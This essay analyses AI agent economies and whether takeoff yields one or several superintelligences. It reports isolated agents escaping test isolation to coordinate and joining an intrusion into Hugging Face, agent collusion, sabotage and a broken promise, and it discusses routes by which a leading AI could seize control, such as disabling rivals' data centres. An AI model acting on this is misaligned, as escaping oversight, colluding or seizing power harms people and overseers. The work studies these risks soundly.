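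An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can also coordinate on a large scale without permission. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during cybersecurity tests found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the agents' work would be graded. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure because the agents had abandoned their assigned tasks. But the agents did coordinate, so poor results on assigned work may understate what they can do together.

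When teams fail, agents often have the information they need but use it badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasting cases. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents at later stages settled on a confident forecast without checking the evidence they had received. In the third, agents trying to reach agreement stayed too close to the midpoint of their views. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies 3,211 failed runs, lists poor information sharing among the rarest problems. If that is true more widely, letting copies transfer their full working state would prevent few of today's failures.

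More intelligent agents might judge evidence better, but Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models would be enough. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compared AI teams to human organisations, which can fail badly if their structure is flawed, even when their members are sophisticated. A superintelligence could presumably also design a better structure, so the argument is stronger for the next few generations of AI than for superintelligence.

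Companies that use AI are not yet growing very large. Imas and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and Koning (2026) that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age. This fits the prediction that firms with competent but poorly coordinated AI will stay small. The finding is weak evidence, though, because it counts only people. A startup with 30 employees and 1,000 AI agents may direct more work than one with 40 employees and no agents.

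Applying Coase's rule also requires knowing the cost of trade between agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares such agents with teams that share a coordinator and a workspace. Separate ownership and private information add new kinds of failure. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent could do the job, or may find that agent only if the request uses the right words. They also make other problems more severe, such as agents distorting the scope of a task when they pass it on. Sometimes an agent fails one owner because it is faithful to another.

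These difficulties are today's version of the search and contracting costs that Coase described. They give AI systems a reason to work within one organisation, even though teams within one organisation also perform poorly. But the comparison lists types of failure without measuring their costs, so we can't yet tell which arrangement is cheaper. Imas and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure how output grows with the number of identical copies when each has the same computing power. To apply Coase's rule, researchers would also have to give the same work to agents with separate owners and measure the agents' costs of finding, paying and checking each other.

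## Do today's AI agents form economies when resources are scarce?

A simpler experiment than comparing firms with markets is to give several agents separate holdings of something scarce and see whether they trade. Most such experiments assign some agents to be buyers and others to be sellers, so their trading is unsurprising. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, assigned no such roles. They told agents to survive and gave them ways to work, vote and send each other energy, but no economic strategy.

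### Six agents and three jobs a day

Each world had six agents that ran on the same family of models, either GPT or DeepSeek. An agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to stay active and 0.08 for each model call, and it dropped out permanently when its energy reached zero. Each day had three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units once an automatic checker had confirmed the solution. Each world lasted up to 25 days.

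The main experiment had twelve worlds. In six of them, the agents elected a leader who assigned the day's puzzles. In the other six, they held the same elections, but the winner was a figurehead and software assigned the puzzles at random.

The agents solved only 62 puzzles across the 12 worlds and lasted about 11 days on average. An agent that never called the model, and so did nothing, could have lasted 12 days on its starting energy.

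The agents sent each other some energy, but not much. Zhang and Shang recorded 86 transfers, averaging about 1.6 units, or half the daily charge. Many were rescues, with 34 going to an agent that could not have met its next daily charge. In 30 of those cases, the recipient survived the charge. The agents also made 18 loans, in which they spoke of a debt and the borrower sent energy back within a day. A loan is exchange in Buchanan's sense, but a rescue may be closer to charity. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers, although their agents had the same tools.

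Zhang and Shang also ran one world without paid work. Its agents sent 83 messages and elected leaders, who chose how much energy to provide from a public supply, but no agent transferred anything to another. Zhang and Shang conclude that balances, elections and a transfer tool are not enough to produce trade without productive work. The evidence is weak because two of the worlds with work also had no transfers, so the lack of transfers in this one could easily be chance. All six of its agents also still had energy when they hit a limit on model calls and stopped, so none needed rescuing.

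### Votes for work

To measure inequality, Zhang and Shang averaged two Gini coefficients, one for the puzzles each agent had received so far and one for the energy it held. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything. Giving the elected leader real power over work raised this average by 0.085. The rise was 0.122 in the GPT worlds and 0.047 in the DeepSeek worlds.

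With only 12 worlds, a difference like this could be luck, so Zhang and Shang checked all 400 ways of relabelling the worlds within each model family. Only 10 gave a difference at least as large, so p = 0.025, which only just met the threshold they had set in advance. Nearly all of the increase came from energy, whose Gini rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for puzzles. The index also counts an agent that has dropped out as having zero energy, so it partly measures which agents dropped out first.

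Leaders with real power assigned more of the work to themselves, but they also wasted less of it. Each world had about 2.7 fewer days with unassigned work, and the longest period any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

Candidates promised work to their supporters only when the winner could deliver it. They made ten such promises in the six worlds with real leaders, and none in the six with figureheads. The leaders kept four of the ten. Three times, an agent asked for a vote, got it, won and gave the voter the promised job. But in one world, an agent offered another a puzzle in return for its vote, won the election and gave the day's work to three other agents. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

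Scarcity therefore produced politics and rationing as well as trade. The leader was a small-scale planner, and the agents bargained over who would lead and whom the winner would favour. Every world with scarce work had an economy in the allocation sense, including the two in which the agents transferred no energy. But Zhang and Shang had built both the elections and the transfers into the world. If they had auctioned the puzzles instead, the agents might have bid for work rather than campaigned.

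### When energy no longer mattered

Zhang and Shang ran three more sets of four worlds, all with real leaders, and made one change in each set. They removed the instruction to survive in one, replaced political words with neutral symbols in another, and let agents continue with no energy in the third.

| Worlds | Number | Transfers | Loans | Promises of work | Votes exchanged for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
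| Leader assigns work | 6 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Leader is a figurehead | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral words for politics | 4 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy not needed to continue | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

The wording made little difference to transfers. The agents made 46 transfers without the instruction to survive and 47 with neutral words, compared with 41 in the four matching worlds of the main experiment. When energy no longer affected survival, transfers fell from 41 to 1. Energy was still finite, but an extra unit no longer let an agent do anything more, so its shadow price was zero.

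The agents still competed for work. They contested 89 elections and made 36 promises of work, up from 9 in the matching worlds. Part of that rise came from the agents living longer, since all of them now survived the full 25 days. The number of promises per agent per day probably less than doubled.

The two model families also behaved differently. The GPT agents stopped trading, and their two worlds account for 39 of the 40 lost transfers. The DeepSeek agents, which had hardly traded in the first place, campaigned more, and their two worlds account for the whole increase in promises. The fall in trade and the rise in campaigning therefore don't show a single group of agents switching from trade to politics.

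It is also odd that agents competed for puzzles when the energy they earned had become useless. Their balances were still on display, so energy may have become a score, like Hirsch's positional goods. A simpler explanation is that the agents competed for puzzles because developers train these models to complete tasks. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

### Markets with buyers and sellers

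Other researchers start with a market and measure how well agents use it. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), 100 agents bought meals for simulated customers from 300 agents that represented restaurants. Each customer wanted particular dishes and extras such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. When the agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. In 60–100% of cases, the agents accepted the first offer they received, though newer models may do so less often. Restaurants therefore gained more from replying quickly than from charging less.

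In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each gave an agent a $100 budget and a short interview about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents negotiated for a week without human help and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets run only for research, some people were represented by a weaker model. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

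In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent correctly predicted 61% of the time which of two books the owner would prefer, against 50% for a coin toss. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. A central planner with the same chats would also have known too little.

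Agents have also run businesses, with less success. Anthropic's first shop was an office vending machine, whose AI manager was told to make a profit. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes a warning from its instructions, "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". In the second phase, according to Anthropic, the business expanded to three cities and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic had also given the manager an AI boss, and discounts fell by about 80%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the results as mixed.

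Even the best models of December 2026 struggled to start businesses of their own. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made 12 sales. The agents had $1,000 for each business and no human help, and they could not contact potential customers uninvited (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Astra lost the least, an average of $89, but sold nothing. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so these results are weak evidence about whether agents could run a business for a year.

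### A town where prices hardly moved

An economy can have money, shops and wages without prices having much effect on what its members do. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a Nepalese lakeside town with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents could take jobs and buy food, and those that owned a business could change its prices and pay wages. Most runs covered two simulated weeks, and the longest covered 26.

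Regmi and colleagues compared towns with few tourists to towns with 12 times as many. Business revenue was 4.6 times higher in the towns with more tourists, but wages were almost the same, and agents changed the price of only about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale. Prices therefore did not spread information as they do in Hayek's example of tin.

The agents were also very reluctant to spend. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had 96.7% of the money 13 simulated days later. People typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. The models were fairly small, and replacing one with another changed every measured outcome, so more capable agents might use prices better. But the experiment shows that agents given the tools of a market won't necessarily use them.

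Agents that do respond to incentives can collude. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which agents with competing profit goals learned to collude and divide up a market without being told to. Most of these markets had only two agents and fixed rules of interaction. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports both collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents.

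### Proposals for agent economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with each other on a vast scale, faster than people can supervise. They call these markets a sandbox economy, and describe it by whether people designed it and how easily events inside it affect the human economy. They think the world is heading for one that nobody designed and that is barely separate from the human economy, so a crash in the agents' markets could quickly spread to it.

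Tomašev and colleagues propose designing these markets in advance. Agents could have their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Auctions could settle competing claims. If two people wanted the same holiday home, one person's assistant could give way in return for payment and spend the money on something that person cared about more. "Mission economies" would use markets to direct computing power and effort towards shared goals, and digital credentials would help agents decide whom to trust. Tomašev and colleagues offer these as untested design options, and warn that people with better agents would get better deals, as later happened in Project Deal.

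Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, finds the warning persuasive but thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each tightly control their own agents, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. That would be a small version of a multipolar world, and the platforms would have to agree on any common currency.

### What carries over to superintelligence

All these models learned from human writing, which is full of loans, bargains and broken campaign promises. The agents may have copied human habits instead of working out that trade would help them. In Project Deal, one agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects it was playing a person online. Zhang and Shang used neutral words, but this doesn't rule out copying, because a model can recognise an election by its rules. Still, the unspent rupees show that agents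 don't copy people in everything. A superintelligence might also start with human habits, but it would be better at noticing when they didn't serve its goals.

Zhang and Shang also gave their agents secure property, so one agent could get another's energy only if the other chose to send it. The experiment therefore can't show why a superintelligence would trade for something it could take, which was the question in the LessWrong discussion. Outside such worlds, agents don't always respect ownership, as the intrusion into Hugging Face showed.

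Zhang and Shang also made the agents separate. All six in a world ran on the same family of models and started out identical, but they lent, bargained and broke promises because each had its own balance and could drop out alone. This supports Hadfield and Koh's point that copies of one AI may compete if each has its own task. But the agents had no way to merge or to live off a common account, so we can't infer that superintelligences with those options would stay separate.

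More capable agents might not have found energy scarce. Six agents used about 29 units of energy a day, counting model calls, while the three daily puzzles yielded 70. A group that could solve all three would have had plenty left over and no need for rescues or emergency loans. Energy would then have stayed scarce only if some agent wanted more than it needed to survive.

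## Does gradual progress lead to several superintelligences or to one?

In the fourth step of the reply, L Rudolf L inferred a multipolar outcome from continuous takeoff. If AI improves in small steps, the first superintelligence should face rivals that are nearly as capable and could defend themselves, so nobody could take control of the world.

Gradual progress could still lead to a single superintelligence. Progress is gradual if each system is only slightly better than its predecessor, but the number of powers depends on how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. Suppose one company builds 100 systems in a row, each 10% better than the last, and its only competitor gives up after matching the tenth. The company's last system is then more than 5,000 times better than the competitor's best.

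Quila accepted that progress might be smooth, but expected it to reach a point where a superintelligence begins to reshape the world. For there to be several, a second would have to appear before the first could affect matter on the other side of the planet, and quila thought the first would need very little time to do this. Another commenter expected a period in which many AIs, each better than people at some tasks and worse at others, would influence whatever came next. Quila agreed that this could happen but didn't see why it would make several superintelligences more likely. One possible reason is that the earlier AIs would improve everyone's defences, so the first superintelligence would have to overcome more than unaided humans.

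The outcome depends on whether the first superintelligence can take control before the next one appears. With a three-week lead, there will probably be one power if it needs a day to take control, and several if it needs two years.

### How the argument developed

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to enter a feedback loop and leave everyone else behind very quickly. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built layer by layer in Chicago in 1942. Each layer changed the reactor only slightly, but past a certain layer, each splitting atom caused on average more than one other to split, and the reaction grew by itself.

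Hanson replied that innovations usually spread. Farming and industry transformed the world, but no single farm or factory took it over. He expected AI to advance through many small improvements that developers would buy, sell and copy, so the whole economy would grow together. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast AI would progress and how much of that progress one project could keep to itself.

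In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom examined when a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. He compared the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between rival projects. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up starts. If it lasts decades, several projects could go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could lead to either outcome.

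Paul Christiano argued for a slower takeoff in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives his definition: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. Even that four-year doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world in a year, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms it more gradually. He expected growth to keep speeding up, so *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?* describes his takeoff as continuous but still fast.

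Christiano's definition counts the whole world's output, no matter who produces it, so a single company could account for nearly all the growth in a slow takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point in 2019 in "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", arguing that a lead of a given number of months covers more progress when progress speeds up.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, which is longer than the four years that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted.

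### Do most AI safety researchers expect continuous takeoff?

L Rudolf L wrote that continuous takeoff is, "as I understand it", the consensus view in AI safety. Surveys provide little direct support for this, mostly because they covered other groups or other questions.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked how likely it was that, once human-level AI existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among leading AI researchers, they were 5% and 50%. These experts thought a fast takeoff unlikely, but most of them didn't work on AI safety, and they answered long before modern language models. The question was also about speed, and a smooth takeoff could still take less than two years.

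A newer study looked at continuity at an earlier stage, on the way to AI that can automate AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people to take part and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. These researchers, from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, disagreed about whether the path to that stage is clear and continuous or whether large obstacles remain. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics were more divided. One company researcher thought self-improvement was already happening gradually. But a smooth path to automated research could still lead to a sudden jump afterwards, and the sample was small and not random.

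Most safety researchers plausibly expect continuous takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which superintelligence arrives very soon, may be compatible with it. But *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?* describes the question as still under debate, and researchers who expect a sudden jump may be less willing to say so in public. It is therefore safer to call continuous takeoff a common view than the consensus.

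### What a fixed lag is worth

Suppose two developers make exactly the same progress, but one is always L months behind. If capability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

One way to measure T is with the time horizons estimated by the research group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which happens to give the same doubling time.

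| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 64 | 67 million |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 4,096 | 4.5 × 10^15 |

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant as long as the doubling time does. At today's pace, with capability doubling every 3.6 months, a follower that is six months behind has about a third of the leader's capability. But if the doubling time shrinks to one month, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 3.2 to 64, even though the follower is still six months behind and neither developer has made a sudden jump.

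A lead can grow even more under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as capability rises. In the simplest version, capability at time t is proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t* is the moment at which the formula reaches infinity. If the follower takes the same path L months later, the ratio is

1 + L/(t* − t)

If the follower is six months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.25 when it has 24 months to go, 2 when it has six, 7 when it has one, and more than 180 on the last day. The ratio grows without limit even though both curves are smooth.

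Growth will slow down as it approaches physical limits, which gives the follower a chance to catch up. Suppose capability doubles every month until it has grown a million-fold, which takes 20 months, and then stops. A leader with a six-month head start is 64 times as capable as the follower from month 6 to month 20, but the follower reaches the same ceiling by month 26. Even a huge lead may therefore be temporary, and the leader would have to use it before it disappeared.

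### Capability is not power

An AI that can do tasks 3.2 times as long as its rival can doesn't give its owner 3.2 times as many factories or soldiers. Even the amount of work the AI does depends on how many copies its owner can run. A follower whose AI does a third as much work per chip gets more done than the leader if the follower has four times as many chips.

Followers could also join forces. At a ratio of 3.2, four of them together could do more AI work than the leader, but at a ratio of 64 it would take more than 64 of them. Numbers also can't always make up for a lack of ability. A thousand amateur chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster.

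To take control of the world, the leader would have to overcome governments, armies and nuclear submarines before they could respond. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years but didn't conquer the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and such a war would have been terrible even for the winner. Bostrom argued that an AI might have fewer reasons for such restraint than a human government. The AI might not share people's moral objections, for example, or have to win over a divided public.

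A small lead could also be enough if the leader had a quick way to use it. If the leader could exploit a software flaw its rivals had missed to disable all their data centres, a 20% advantage might be enough. If it needed to build a robot army first, the time to build factories would matter more. At Davidson and Hadshar's initial pace of one doubling a year, a six-month lead would give it only 1.4 times as many robots as a rival.

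Quila's argument is strongest if a superintelligence could take control mainly through software or persuasion, and weaker if it would need a lot of new hardware, because building it would give rivals time to finish their own superintelligences. Quila's near-optimal agent would be the most likely to find a quick route to control, but the first system to outperform large organisations might not find one.

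### What helps followers catch up

Followers can save time by copying, because they don't have to explore the leader's dead ends. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts arguments about takeoff by their assumptions, argues that selling an advance in AI to others favours several powers, while keeping it for the developer's own use could favour one. Even developers that keep their methods secret may find it most profitable to rent out the AI. A rival with enough money could then use the rented AI to help build its own.

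Renting out an AI also lets competitors distill it, which means training their own model on the stronger model's outputs. They don't need its code to do this. Knowledge also spreads when employees change jobs, spies steal files or two groups discover the same thing independently. For such reasons, three of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies could keep a lead through secrecy.

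In ten of the 25 interviews, researchers said that financial pressure would push companies to release AI that can do AI research. A startup founder thought that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Shared suppliers also make it harder for one company to pull ahead. Most AI companies depend on the same few chipmakers, and a chipmaker has little reason to sell all its best products to one customer if others will pay as much.

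Diminishing returns may also hold the leader back. A better AI that would save a company 1% of its costs may not pay for the research if the company is small. Once the leader has made every improvement that is worth the money, followers can catch up while it waits for its market to grow. But *Paths to singleton* suggests that if AI research became the most profitable investment of all, a leader might put all its AI's work into further improvement and gain a lead that nobody could close.

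### What helps a leader pull away

Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. The most common reason, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that releasing a system would speed up competitors. Another, mentioned in ten, was that chips can't serve customers and do research at the same time. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, so a company might gain more by using its AI than by selling it. Companies could also sell a weaker version and keep the best one, which would bring in revenue while making distillation less useful.

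Control over chips can also widen a lead. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These export controls can set Chinese companies back relative to American ones, but they don't give one American company a lead over another. If the controls work, the leading powers are more likely to all be in one country, but there could still be several of them rather than a singleton.

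AI that does AI research may be the strongest force for widening a lead. Suppose such AI doubles the leader's speed and the follower has no equivalent. After a year, a six-month lead becomes 18 months of progress at the old speed. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio between the two developers grows from 3.2 to 32. If both have equally useful research AI, the ratio grows much less.

Whether this feedback keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought studied this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use a number r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software also doubles the speed of research. In a simple version of this model, each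 doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the pace is constant. At r = 2 each doubling takes only 71% as long, so if the first takes 3.6 months, the next three take about 2.5, 1.8 and 1.3. At r = 0.5 each takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

Estimates of r are very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from past progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A follower one year behind the leader could then be three or ten years behind at the old pace, unless it copied the leader or automated its own research in time.

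A shortage of chips could stop this. If each idea has to be tested in a large experiment, a million AI researchers may achieve little more than a thousand would with the same chips. The developer with more chips would then have the advantage, even if its AI was slightly worse.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A leader might end up with nearly everything without attacking anyone. Davidson considered this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), another Forethought essay. Countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same shares of world output, but if a larger economy also grows faster, its share can keep rising.

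Suppose two economies have outputs of 60 and 40, and each grows every year by a percentage equal to a tenth of its output, so the first starts out growing at 6% and the second at 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower is almost three times richer than at the start, and the leader has taken nothing from it. But the follower's share has fallen from 40% to 2%.

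The model assumes each country depends on its own growth. If the follower can buy the leader's robots or learn how to make them, both may grow at similar rates. The leader may also need minerals or land from the follower and have to pay for them. And a country with 2% of world output could still have nuclear weapons, so outgrowing other countries doesn't automatically create a singleton. But it does make a multipolar world less secure, because the leader could later afford things no other country could match.

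MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to act in advance to prevent such concentration. They suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and ensuring that many parties keep access to the best AI. If governments did this, several powers might survive even a very fast takeoff.

### How close are the developers?

The leading companies of late 2026 are close enough to overtake each other. A LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, compared their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and the company led for a while. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. This is evidence that gradual progress leads to several powers, since OpenAI's breakthrough didn't give it a lasting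 advantage.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. As long as developers keep releasing open-weight models, these limit how far a leading company can get ahead of everyone else. At the current doubling time, a lag of a few months puts the leader ahead by a factor of two or three. If the doubling time fell to a month, the same lag would put the leader much further ahead, so METR's finding that progress has sped up points towards one power unless followers shorten their lag.

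Other measures make the gap between AI and real power look larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the difference was growing. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Real work is often harder to check, so a lead on benchmarks may take longer to become a real-world lead.

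### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of progress at Anthropic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own research probably caused most of this acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

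If METR is right and Anthropic's rivals don't benefit as much, this points towards one power. But nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may have reached the gains from reasoning models later than OpenAI did, which would make the acceleration another case of catching up. If so, progress should settle into a new steady pace, whereas a feedback loop could keep accelerating it.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expected full automation of AI research sooner because of the findings, but thought an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely. The speed of progress had doubled without a matching acceleration in computing, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Shortages of computing could still slow research later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. Davidson added that full automation would make progress two to three times faster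 even if it never led to runaway growth.

OpenAI's data show a sharper change. The company published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to solve problems and assist people. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

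The sharp fall could be the start of runaway progress, but a more ordinary explanation is that a company was again catching up. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. The ECI shows no similar break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use additional output to solve a problem.

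Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in December. Jared Kaplan (2026) warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the later stage of training. The two companies' curves also can't show who is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own data. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

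### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public models may understate the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI also has an unreleased model, so the companies' public products don't show how far ahead or behind each one is.

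Some hidden leads are probably small. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, compared two of Anthropic's internal models with public ones from the same dates and found differences worth about three weeks of progress. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a gain of only about 14%. But the internal and public models were probably different versions of the same models, so we can learn little from the comparison about a whole new generation that a company keeps to itself.

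Secrecy also makes the gap harder to measure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. If rivals could use that information, secrecy may protect Anthropic's lead, but leaks could reduce it.

Computing power may protect a lead less than people expect. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A hundred thousand H100 chips could do that many in about five weeks at a third of their full speed. Those chips make up less than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, so many organisations could do the final training run if they knew how. They would still need computing power for experiments and for running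 the finished model on a large scale.

The companies could also decide to stay close together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their AIs well enough. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's data shows competitors more clearly where it stands. A leader that stopped at such a limit would give the others time to catch up. But if one developer secretly continued while the rest waited, the agreement would give it a larger lead.

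## Would several superintelligences trade, fight or merge?

If takeoff leaves several powers, they will have an exchange economy only if each can keep what it owns. Without a world government to protect property, a power's holdings are safe only if its rivals expect to do worse by attacking than by making a deal.

### Why a deal can beat a war

War destroys resources that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight when they could agree in advance on a settlement that both prefer. His model requires only two parties, the odds of victory and the losses from fighting, so it can also describe AIs.

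Suppose two powers dispute resources worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war would take everything. The stronger side has a 0.7 chance of winning, and war would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger side and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the weaker. Both prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger side between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, the range runs from

p − c₁ to p + c₂

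where p is the stronger side's chance of winning, c₁ is its cost of fighting and c₂ is the weaker side's cost. The more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal.

The model assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. If both want the same indivisible thing, they could still hold a lottery with chances of 0.7 and 0.3 and avoid the losses of a war. But the loser could start the war anyway. Powell (2006) concludes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the real difficulty in such cases is making the parties keep their word.

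### How deals break down

Secrets can hide the range of possible deals. Suppose the stronger side has found a flaw in its rival's software and puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, while the rival, unaware of the flaw, puts that chance at 0.6. The stronger side will accept no less than 0.8, and the rival will concede no more than 0.7. Revealing the flaw would settle the disagreement, but the rival would then fix the flaw. Claiming to have a secret weapon wouldn't help, because a power without one would gain by making the same claim.

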